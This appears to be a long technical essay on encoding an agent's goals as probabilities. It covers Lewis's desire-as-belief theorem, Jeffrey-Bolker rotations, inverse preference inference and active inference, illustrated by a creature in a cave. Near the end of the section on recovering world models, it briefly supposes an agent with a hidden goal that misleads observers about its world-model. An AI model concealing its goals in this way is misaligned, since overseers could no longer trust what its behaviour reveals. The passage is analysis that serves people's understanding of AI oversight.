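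Lowering the credences makes the thesis consistent but absurd. If six friends fall overboard and each life counts equally, saving one is worth a sixth of saving all. The credence that saving a particular friend is good could then be no higher than the credence that a fair die will show a six. If someone instead has credence 0.9 that saving Ann is good and 0.95 that saving Ann and a second friend is good, then saving both is only about 5% more desirable than saving Ann alone, and nobody would go to much trouble to rescue the second friend.

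The thesis treats how likely something is to be good as if it were how good it might be. Russell and Hawthorne make the same point with a box that probably holds something mildly pleasant, such as socks, but might hold a deadly python. Getting the box is very likely to be good, but few people would want it.

An equation that keeps the two quantities apart was already available. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness:

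V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

Say that the world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 1 if one survives and 2 if both do. Saving both then has a value of 2 and saving only Ann has a value of 1, yet the agent can be certain that both rescues would be good. The colleague's remark about Meane is no problem either, because the probabilities are conditional on A, and the remark rules out only worlds in which A is false.

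Broome holds that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this equation, and that neither side needs Lewis's equation. They can still disagree about whether a world's goodness ultimately depends on people's desires, as Humeans think. Weintraub and several other critics also reply that Lewis refuted a view his opponents need not hold. This may well answer Lewis's argument against Hume's opponents, but it changes little for a designer, because the equation V(A) = P(A°) is unworkable whether or not any philosopher believed it.

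Broome's equation is expected utility in different words. An earlier draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), shows that if every world's degree of goodness is its utility, grouping the terms of Jeffrey's formula by degree gives Broome's equation. The credences are about what will happen and the degrees of goodness supply the values, so the equation does not turn desire into belief. Williams notes a drawback for opponents of Hume, which is that only judgements about complete outcomes motivate the agent directly. It is natural to want other beliefs to do so too, such as the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

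A later result also counts against the equation. In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three further conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Anyone who accepts the thesis must therefore give up at least one of the conditions, which seem reasonable according to the paper. The result does not threaten expected utility itself, because expected utility has models with any number of outcomes and credences.

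### Value claims that change their content

On the news scale, learning A should bring its value to the neutral point, but the right-hand side of Broome's equation appears not to change, because conditioning on A twice is the same as conditioning on it once. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* resolves this conflict by letting the propositions about goodness change their content. "The world is good to degree 50" picks out whichever worlds currently have a value of 50. In the example of the 100 dollars, the worlds in which the money arrives are good to degree 50 before the letter comes and good to degree 0 afterwards.

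The draft extends this treatment to a generalised desire-as-belief thesis, in which V(A) is the average of the degrees to which A might be good, weighted by the credence that A is good to each degree. The thesis is consistent with Bayes's rule and Jeffrey's theory when the content shifts in the right way. So Lewis's theorem does not rule out every fixed relationship between desires and beliefs about value.

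How much this helps depends on what causes the shift. If learning only moves the zero point, the ranking of worlds stays the same and the change of content is harmless. Bradley and Stefánsson say that someone who believes in objective values can think of the shift this way, as a change in the numbers while the ranking from better to worse stays fixed. A designer can get the same choices by fixing the utilities from the start, without any propositions that change their content.

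Hájek and Pettit proposed a more permissive version of this idea earlier. In Lewis's thesis, a single function assigns to each A the proposition that A is good, and this function has to work for every agent and every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit require only that each state of mind have some such function, which can differ from one state to another. After the colleague's remark, the voter still values hiring Meane at 0.6 but has credence 0.75 in the old A°. The words "hiring Meane would be good" may now express a different proposition, in which the voter has credence 0.6. The proof assumed that A° stayed the same, so it no longer applies.

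Some theories of ethics do treat "good" like this. According to one form of subjectivism, "A is good" means "I approve of A", so its meaning depends on the speaker, as the meaning of "I" does. Hájek and Pettit argue that the same can be true of "right". If the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own estimate, then which act is right changes with the agent's credences.

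Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it too easy. If any proposition will do, then for each A we need only find one whose credence happens to equal V(A), even if it has nothing to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply to Lewis succeeds even if it is easy, and that a theory of ethics could put real limits on what "good" may mean in each state of mind.

They also discuss the worry that if one person called the hiring good and another denied it, the two would no longer disagree, since each would only be reporting their own attitude. They answer that if both people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that something has gone wrong for at least one of them, so they still have something to argue about. Russell and Hawthorne raise a different difficulty for such proposals, which is that people are not always in a position to know their own states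 of mind.

The escape is logically sound but a poor way to represent a goal. A person who sets the goal wants "good" to mean the same thing tomorrow as today. If its meaning can change with the agent's desires, the equation will always hold, so nobody can use it to check whether the agent's values have drifted.

### Desire as conditional belief

The proof shows that P(A°) and P(A° | A) can come apart, and that Jeffrey's formula goes with P(A° | A). In 1989 the philosopher Huw Price proposed using the conditional credence from the start:

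V(A) = P(A° | A)

For the voter, this is 0.6 before and after the colleague's remark. It is still 0.6 after the voter learns that Meane got the job, so Invariance holds and the proof produces no contradiction.

Lewis accepted that this thesis was consistent but objected that it was a different one. A single complete world w settles every question, including whether w is good, so P(w° | w) is either 1 or 0, whatever the agent believes. Let G be the proposition that one of the worlds with value 1 is actual. By Jeffrey's formula, V(A) equals P(G | A), the probability of a good outcome given A. Lewis called this position Desire by Necessity and said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". It implies that all rational agents aim at the same G, which is a much stronger claim than that beliefs about the good can motivate.

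Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, replies that different agents could have different versions of G, so two rational agents with the same beliefs could still want different things. This reading is more useful for safe encodings because a designer wants to choose the goal. Once chosen, however, G works like a utility function with two levels, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The values come from the choice of G, and the credences are only the probabilities that each action will succeed.

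Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof is unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It would trivially be good for H to be true and trivially not good for H to be false, so by the thesis H has value 1 and its negation has value 0. Averaging these shows that a tautology has value P(H). The same holds after the agent learns A, so the value of A is P(H | A). But by the thesis, the value of A is also P(A°). Therefore

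P(A°) = P(H | A)

Campbell concludes that P(A°) is a conditional credence, although it looks like an unconditional one. Conditioning on A a second time has no effect, so A and A° remain independent whatever the agent learns. On this view, Lewis went wrong by treating A and A° as two ordinary propositions that can overlap in any way.

No ordinary proposition can play this role. Lewis proved in 1976 that there is no general way to find a proposition whose probability always equals a given conditional probability. Russell and Hawthorne give a short version of that proof, and the same method applies here. If the agent learns H, P(H | A) becomes 1, so A° must be certain. If the agent learns that H is false, P(H | A) becomes 0, so A° must be certainly false. A° is therefore true exactly when H is true, apart from cases with probability zero, so P(A°) equals P(H). By Campbell's equation, P(H | A)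 must then also equal P(H), whatever A is. All actions compatible with both good and bad outcomes would be equally good, and the voter would have no reason to prefer Meane to Neiss.

Campbell anticipates the appeal to the 1976 result and replies that this would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that the earlier result is controversial. The first point is fair, but if credences obey Bayes's rule and A° is a proposition, the contradiction still arises, just in a different place. Someone who denies that A° is a proposition is left with V(A) = P(H | A), which again treats desire as conditional belief.

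### Causal decision theory

Jeffrey's formula measures how good the news of A would be, which isn't always how much good A would do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Taking only the opaque box is better news, since it suggests that the million is there. But the million is already either there or not, and taking both boxes brings in 1,000 dollars more in either case. Causal decision theory therefore weights outcomes by how likely an action would be to bring them about, not by how strongly it indicates them.

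In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) argue that opponents of Hume can escape the theorem by measuring desire by causal expected value, because Invariance then fails. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with even credences about whether the million is there would give taking both boxes a causal value of 501,000 dollars. If it learned that it had taken both, it would conclude that the opaque box was almost certainly empty, and the value would drop to little more than 1,000 dollars. Lewis accepted causal decision theory as a guide to choice but thought Jeffrey's formula was the right measure of desire.

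Williams shows that most versions of the escape fail. The new proof replaces learning A with supposing that A is true, even if it is not. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so the value of A is the same before and after the agent supposes it. The thesis then implies that supposing A does not change the agent's credence in A°. For an agent that knows the objective chances, this means that the chance of A° given A equals the chance of A°. But the chances could shift as the voter's credences did, and then the equality would fail too. A similar argument applies to agents that know how their actions cause outcomes, because their causal weights are ordinary conditional probabilities.

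One version of causal decision theory avoids the contradiction. It defines the probability of an outcome, on the supposition of A, as the probability that the outcome would have happened if A had been the case. "A is good" can then mean "if A were the case, G would be". Williams rejects this version because it can give bad advice. In one example, the devil offers a game with a long series of coin flips. The player goes to hell if every flip lands heads and otherwise gets two sweets, while anyone who declines gets one sweet. On some theories of "would", it is true that the coins wouldn't all land heads if someone played. An agent using those theories gives hell no weight and plays for the extra sweet. The objection depends on particular theories of "would", but Williams expects similar trouble whenever probabilities defined this way differ from the chances.

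Even where the causal approach avoids the contradiction, it does not fix the simple thesis. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that saving Ann and Bob does about twice as much good as saving Ann alone, but the credence that a rescue is good cannot exceed 1.

Byrne and Hájek offer two other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The first is that the theorem applies only to extremely idealised agents. That may be right about people, but it is little help to someone designing an algorithm to update by Bayes's rule. The second is that decision theory cannot express what Hume's opponents believe. This would protect their view from the theorem, but a view that cannot be stated in terms of credences and values gives no way to encode values as credences.

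### Which encodings the theorem rules out

The proof and the replies suggest that the theorem rules out other encodings of values as probabilities only if they meet three conditions. The value of a thing must be an unconditional credence, that credence must belong to the same distribution that evidence updates, and it must be in a proposition with a fixed meaning, since otherwise Hájek and Pettit's reply applies. This criterion is an inference, not a published result.

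Lewis's theorem therefore does not apply to a goal distribution that is fixed and separate from the agent's beliefs. The creature in the cave has a goal distribution g of 0.9 on 37°C and 0.1 on 34°C. Suppose that wearing a coat guarantees 37°C, that going without one leads to 34°C if the weather is freezing and to 37°C otherwise, and that the creature scores each action by the average of ln g. The draught raises its credence in freezing weather from 0.2 to 0.43, which lowers the score of going without a coat from −0.54 to −1.05. The evidence has changed how much the creature wants the coat, as it should, but the scores of the two temperatures are still −0.11 and −2.30. Learning that it has gone without a coat would not change the score of doing so, provided its forecast had already allowed for everything this told it. All this holds only if evidence does not change g.

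Conditional credences also avoid the theorem, but they can still violate the requirement that evidence must not shift values. Suppose the creature has no separate goal distribution and values each temperature by the probability of some event G, "success", given that temperature. If it learned that 37°C and success do not occur together, Bayes's rule would set the probability of success at 37°C to zero, and the creature would stop wanting to be warm. To prevent this, a designer has to fix the probability of success for each outcome and ensure that no evidence bears on it directly. This matters for control as inference, in which an agent plans by assuming success. For active inference, which represents goals as expectations, the designer needs to check whether observations update the same distribution that represents the goal.

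## Why choices alone cannot separate probability from value

A designer who wrote an agent's code can look up which of its distributions is the forecast and which is the goal. If an observer sees only the agent's choices, many different pairs of credences and values fit them equally well, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows how it ranks every proposition.

### One ranking, many pairs

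The result concerns Jeffrey's decision theory, which values a proposition by how good the news of it would be. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated which pairs of credences and values represent the same preferences, and Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the conditions in full. If credences P and values V fit an agent's preferences, so does the pair

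P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive, so that better propositions still rank above worse ones.
- cV(A) + d is positive for every A the agent considers possible, so that no probability falls to zero or below.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a tautology, so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

Bolker assumed that any proposition can be split into more specific ones, as "I go swimming" splits into swimming with a cramp and swimming without one. Under that assumption, no other pairs of credences and values fit the preferences. When c is 0, the credences stay the same and the values change only in scale and zero point, as utilities always can. Any other c moves part of the preferences from the values into the credences.

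Suppose an agent gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each and values them at 1, 0 and −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the factor cV + d is 1.5 for the first outcome, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| First or second | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Second | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First or third | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
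| Second or third | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The propositions have the same order in both value columns, with the same tie. Under the new credences, the first outcome has 3/5 of the weight in "first or second", so the value of that proposition is 3/5 of 2/3, or 2/5. This still lies between the values of the two outcomes.

Here c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of the first outcome can be anything between 0 and 2/3. The probability of the second outcome stays at 1/3 because that outcome is exactly as good as a tautology.

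An observer can still use the ranking to compare the probabilities of equally good things. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is better or worse than both, and no two of them can be true together. Then "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good only if A and B are equally probable. The ambiguity affects comparisons between things of different value.

### Why a coin toss does not settle it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory constrains utilities more tightly because it includes preferences between arbitrary lotteries. If an agent assigns three outcomes values of 1, 0 and −1, a fair coin toss between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. If it assigns them values of 2/3, 0 and −2, the toss is worth −2/3, so the agent should prefer the second outcome. Offering the agent the toss therefore seems to show which values it has.

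The test works only if the agent believes the coin is fair whatever the prizes. Under the second pair, an agent that is indifferent between the toss and the second outcome must believe that the coin has a 3/4 chance of landing on the side that brings the first outcome. This belief is odd, but it is consistent with the agent's choice.

Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory leaves such lotteries out because assigning fine weather to heads and rain to tails means imagining that a coin toss controls the weather. Jeffrey preferred to let agents keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, and thought this was the theory's main advantage. As a result, an agent's preferences provide less information about its probabilities.

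The second pair can also make an action look like evidence about something it does not affect. Suppose the creature in the cave has credence 0.2 in freezing weather and is equally likely to take its coat or leave it, whatever the weather. As before, any walk with a coat is worth 7, a mild walk without one 10 and a freezing walk without one 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.08 and d = 0.4, the values of taking and leaving the coat change from 7 and 8 to about 7.3 and 7.7, so leaving it is still better. But the creature's credence in freezing weather is now 0.2 if it takes the coat and about 0.08 if it leaves it. An observer can rule out every c except 0 by assuming that the creature's choice about the coat gives it no evidence about the weather, but the observer has to supply that assumption.

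### The geometric picture

Rosas and colleagues call these changes Jeffrey–Bolker rotations and cite the AI researcher Abram Demski, who described a geometric version in 2018. In this version, each proposition is an arrow from the origin that goes P to the right and P × V upwards. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's value, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have higher slopes. If two propositions cannot both be true, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other".

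The three outcomes in the table start as the arrows (1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 0) and (1/3, −1/3). The change of pair slides each tip sideways by half its height, to (1/2, 1/3), (1/3, 0) and (1/6, −1/3), and keeps the slopes in the same order. In general, stretching, slanting or turning the whole picture preserves the preferences, as long as the picture is not flipped and every arrow still points to the right. The arrows represent the preferences, and the choice of axes determines how much of each arrow counts as probability.

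The probabilities are unique when some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. In the picture, the arrows then come as close as you like to pointing straight up and straight down, so any slant or turn would push some of them past the vertical and make their probabilities negative. In the formula, a positive c makes the probabilities of sufficiently bad propositions negative, and a negative c does the same for sufficiently good ones, so c must be 0.

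If an agent's values are unlimited in only one direction, its choices still cannot separate its probabilities from its values. Suppose an agent values each world by its number of paperclips, with no upper limit, and expects nine on average. Setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 0.1 turns a value of V into 10V/(V + 1), which never reaches 10, and makes worlds with many paperclips more probable. The agent's preferences stay the same, so an observer cannot tell from them whether its values have an upper limit.

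Broome adds that nobody has given an intuitive description of preferences whose values are unlimited in both directions. Such preferences have no best or worst proposition, but some other preferences also lack both. A goal distribution over finitely many outcomes, none with probability zero, always corresponds to limited values, so the ambiguity between probability and value remains.

### Object duality

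Rosas and colleagues treat the rotation as one case of a wider symmetry they call object duality. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and a product is the same in either order. If the utilities are not negative and have a finite, positive sum, dividing them by that sum gives numbers that could be probabilities, and multiplying the probabilities by the same sum gives numbers that could be utilities.

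For example, a gamble with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and utilities of 1, 2 and 3 has an expected utility of 5/3. Swapping the roles of probability and utility gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the same expected utility. An observer who knows what the agent's actions affect can easily detect the swap, because the actions change only the probabilities in the original description and only the utilities in the swapped one.

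A less drastic exchange multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends on that outcome's utility, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and divides the utility by the same factor. Rosas and colleagues show that this preserves preferences if the factor has the form α + βu, where α and every factor are positive. An expected utility of E then becomes E/(α + βE), which increases with E.

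Other factors can change the ranking. A fair toss between utilities of 0 and 2 is as good as a certain utility of 1. But if the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(u), renormalizes, and divides its utility by exp(u), the toss has an expected utility of 0.24 and the certain outcome has 0.37. So dividing utilities does not always compensate for giving good outcomes extra probability.

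### When a prize is worth more in some states than others

In Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, an agent chooses between acts that bring different prizes in different states of the world. This rules out the coat example, because the choice of act is assumed not to change the probabilities of the states. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Savage's axioms yield unique credences only if each prize has the same utility in every state, and that choices cannot confirm that it does.

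The reason is a line of algebra. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s and u the utility of the prize it receives there. For any other credences q that give every state a positive probability,

p(s) × u = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u

An agent with credences p would make the same choices if its credences were q and prizes mattered p(s)/q(s) times as much to it in each state s. Any q that gives every state a positive probability works here, whereas Jeffrey's theory allows only a limited family of alternatives.

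Building on work by Schervish and colleagues, Baccelli gives an example with two currencies, dollars and crowns. A crown is worth one dollar if some event E happens and two dollars if it doesn't. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if E happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that dollars are equally valuable either way concludes that the person's credence in E is 1/2.

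An observer who counts in crowns sees that the same person is indifferent between getting one crown if E happens and half a crown if it doesn't. If a crown is worth the same to that person whether or not E happens, their credence in E must be 1/3. Both observers have seen the same bets, and no further bet of this kind can show which of them is right.

One remedy is to go beyond choice data and ask people what they believe. Another is to study agents that can influence the event. If someone would pay to make E more likely, with the prizes held fixed, then the same prize is worth more to them if E happens. Baccelli argues that such influence is not always necessary, and that the problem is less severe for some agents that do not maximise expected utility.

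### Optimists, realists and inspection

In the three-outcome example, setting a to 0.5 instead of 1 changes the values to 1/3, 0 and −1. The original pair of probabilities and values describes a realist, who thinks the three outcomes are equally likely and values the best one a full unit above the middle one. The new pair describes an optimist, who thinks the best outcome is three times as likely as the worst but values it only a third of a unit above the middle one. Both agents value the worst outcome one unit below the middle one, and they make the same choices despite their differences.

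Waiting for the agent to learn does not separate its probabilities from its values. The ranking already covers every proposition of the form "A and the evidence", so if two agents have the same ranking and both follow Bayes's rule, their rankings will still match after any observation.

An inspector trying to recover a goal distribution faces the same ambiguity. At a temperature of 1, the exponential formula gives a goal distribution of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the realist, and about 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13 for the optimist. Either could be the agent's goal, provided the inspector also adopts the matching world-model.

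The difference matters once someone changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose developers replace its forecast with an accurate one that gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The realist makes the same choices as before. The optimist used to rank "first or third" equal to the second outcome, but now values "first or third" at −1/3 and avoids it. Similarly, if developers infer an agent's values from its choices and copy them into a system with better beliefs, the copy may choose differently even if their model matched the original's choices perfectly.

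### Agents that may be irrational

So far the agent has been perfectly rational, but people are not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. They assume that the observer knows the environment and can already predict everything the person will do.

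Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. The observer therefore cannot rule out that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, whereas Bolker's transformations never reverse a preference.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

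- The person wants nothing and follows this behaviour regardless.
- Every action the person takes is rewarding in itself, and they always take the most rewarding one.
- Every action the person takes is unpleasant in itself, and they always take the most unpleasant one.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a short program can turn the behaviour into each of these three explanations. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its opposite.

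The paper's case that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is a conjecture. They argue that the sensible account would have to specify many biases precisely. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Neither problem affects the sign reversal, which needs only a language in which negation is short.

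People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI system learn the rest from data. Nine years later, Levine still says it is impossible to recover a goal and a world-model together from behaviour without further assumptions.

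### Looking inside the agent

These results show a limit on what people can learn from an agent's choices, but its internals may contain more information. If a program stores its forecast and its goal in separate tables, an inspector can read both. The inspector can also edit the forecast and see how the program's choices change, which would identify the optimist in the earlier example.

For a trained network, researchers first have to find the tables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a 2022 experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for boards outside the training data.

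That experiment located part of a world-model, but an inspector also needs to find the agent's goals. Such methods often train a second model, called a probe, to read the network's activations, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. A network also may not store forecasts and goals separately, in which case there might be no fact about which of Bolker's pairs is right.

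### Changing the environment when the goal is known

Richens and Everitt instead assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, can change the environment in many ways, and tells the agent about each change. They prove that if the agent responds optimally to every change in a large family, its choices almost always determine the causal relationships among all the variables that affect its utility, and the probabilities involved. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

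Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only if a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B only if it is 0. When the variable is 0, B cures 60% of patients. The observer sets the variable to 1 with probability α and raises α until the agent switches from B to A. If the agent switches at α = 0.4, it expects B to cure 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of patients and must expect the same of A. So its estimate of A's cure rate when the variable is 1 is 0.36/0.4, or 90%.

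We need to know the utility to do this calculation. If the agent cared 1.5 times as much about a cure from A, perhaps because A is painless, the same switching point would imply a cure rate of only 60%. Like Savage's choices, the switching point fixes the product of probability and utility, so we can recover one only if we know the other.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and that its decision does not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove the latter assumption. They also expect agents that handle fewer changes to reveal less complete models.

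The 2025 paper covers agents whose actions do change the environment. The observer gives the agent many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and watches which of two alternatives it pursues. Richens and colleagues prove that these choices determine the probability of every transition between states, to within a margin of error that shrinks as n grows. For example, if an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, its choices determine a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.075.

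In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some of the goals. But an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without its choices constraining the transition probabilities at all, so agents that pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing about them.

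Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and behaviour, in which any two can determine the third. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and an environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and an environment, though it may need to see the agent in several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it also needs assumptions about how rational the agent is. The new method derives the environment from behaviour and a goal. It assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given, so an agent with a hidden goal could lead the observer to the wrong world-model.

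## Active inference: goals written as expectations

Active inference explains an agent's beliefs and its actions with the same mathematics. Karl Friston proposed it as a theory of the brain, and researchers have since built planning algorithms on it. An active inference agent's goal is a probability distribution over what it will observe, which the literature often calls a prior belief. Versions of the theory differ on whether the goal really is one of the agent's beliefs, and this difference matters a lot for safety.

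### Perception as free-energy minimisation

An agent usually can't observe the state of the world directly, so it has to work out how probable each hidden state is from what it does observe. Bayes's rule gives the exact answer, but it needs the total probability of the observation, summed over every possible state. With many states, the sum takes too long. Active inference replaces it with a search: the agent considers candidate distributions q over the hidden states and adopts the one with the lowest variational free energy. Levine gives two equal expressions for this quantity:

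F(q, x) = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(x, z)] = KL(q‖p(z | x)) − ln p(x)

Here x is the observation, z is the hidden state, p is the agent's world-model (the "generative model" in most papers), and E_q is an average weighted by q. The agent can compute the first expression without the long sum. The second expression is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on q, plus the divergence of q from the credences that Bayes's rule would give. Changing q to lower the total therefore brings q closer to those credences.

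The creature in the cave started with credence 0.2 in freezing weather and then felt a draught. Its free energy is 0.98 nats if it keeps that credence and 1.71 if it becomes certain that the weather is freezing. Free energy is lowest, at 0.87 nats, when the credence is 0.43, which is also the credence that Bayes's rule gives. This minimum is the surprise of the draught itself, which no change of belief can reduce, so the creature has to act to be less surprised in future.

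### Planning by expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs about an observation that has already arrived. Plans need a score for observations that have not, and active inference uses the expected free energy:

G(π) = Σ E[ln(1/g(x))] − Σ I(z; x)

Both sums run over the future steps of the plan π, and a plan with a lower overall score is better. The first sum adds up the average surprise of the observations the agent forecasts, measured against its goal distribution g. This is the cross-entropy that an agent minimises to maximise expected utility. The second adds up the information gain, or how much the agent expects each observation to reveal about the hidden state.

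Suppose the creature has felt the draught, and its goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. It can stay at the back of the cave, where it will feel warm in any weather, or go to the entrance, where it will feel cold if the weather is freezing and warm if it is mild. The table gives the rounded scores, in nats, for this goal and for a less sharp one.

| Goal (warm / cold) | Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
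|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Stay | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Go to the entrance | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | Stay | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | Go to the entrance | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The creature stays with the first goal and goes out to look with the second. The two goals represent the same preference at different temperatures, because doubling the temperature turns odds of nine to one into odds of three to one. An agent that maximised expected utility and cared only about warmth would stay in both cases, unless the knowledge could improve a later choice. As Levine explains, such an agent values information only as a means, while an active inference agent values it directly, as a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation. The drawback is that the agent's ranking of plans depends on the temperature as well as its preferences. Utility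 theory does not fix the temperature, yet it determines how much cold the creature will put up with to learn about the weather.

The same score can be written in other forms. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares four from the literature. The best known is "risk plus ambiguity". Risk is the KL divergence of the forecast observations from the goal distribution. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the hidden state. At the cave entrance, the weather determines what the creature feels, so the ambiguity is zero and the whole score of 0.36 is risk.

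The risk term brings back the bonus for unpredictable outcomes, which is the difference between KL divergence and cross-entropy. The ambiguity term cancels the part of this bonus that comes from sensory noise, but what counts as sensory noise depends on how the designer models the world. An agent that tosses a coin and looks at it gains 0.69 nats of information if its model represents the side showing as a hidden state of the world, but none if its model represents the result as sensory noise.

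Finally, the agent turns each plan's score, G, into a probability proportional to exp(−G). With the sharper goal, staying gets a probability of 0.56 and going out gets 0.44. Formally, these numbers are the agent's credences about what it will do, which is one reason the theory's supporters describe wanting as a kind of expecting.

### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that agents that avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and never leave it. Levine shows that this objection arises if the agent's own forecast replaces the goal distribution. Its expected surprise would then be the entropy of that forecast, which is lowest where the least happens. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing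 surprise.

The standard answer is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable a creature's sensations are from how improbable they are under its model, which includes inborn expectations such as being well fed and hydrated. A person in a dark room can predict every sensation, but the situation is still very improbable for a person. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that it might not be improbable for a bat. A second answer relies on curiosity. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Beren Millidge summarises a reply to the critics Sun and Firestone, which argues that the information term is enough to make an agent leave the room.

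Curiosity is the weaker answer. In the table, the creature with the sharper goal stays at the back of its cave even though it could learn about the weather at the entrance. Information gain also shrinks as an agent gets to know its surroundings, whereas hunger does not. The creature eventually leaves because its goal distribution makes an empty stomach improbable. This reply defeats the objection, but it relies on goals that avoiding surprise does not supply. A designer has to put them into g, and if the designer includes warmth but forgets food, the creature will stay in its cave and starve.

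### Goals inside the predictive model

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that two different theories share a name. Both are versions of predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. In the version they call optimistic, the agent has only one model, and its goals are predictions in that model. It predicts a full stomach and a body temperature of 37°C, and acts to make these predictions come true. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match.

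The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs, and that a single construct can play the roles of both belief and desire.

A prediction that is meant to cause action has to survive evidence against it. In active inference, whether it does depends on precision, the weight the agent gives to a prediction or a piece of evidence. Suppose the creature expects 37°C, its thermometer reads 35°C, and both distributions are bell-shaped. Under Bayes's rule, its estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision. With equal weights, the estimate is 36°C. It is 36.8°C if the expectation has nine times the weight of the reading, and 35.2°C if the reverse is true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* calls precision zero-sum, because giving more weight to the expectation means giving less to the reading.

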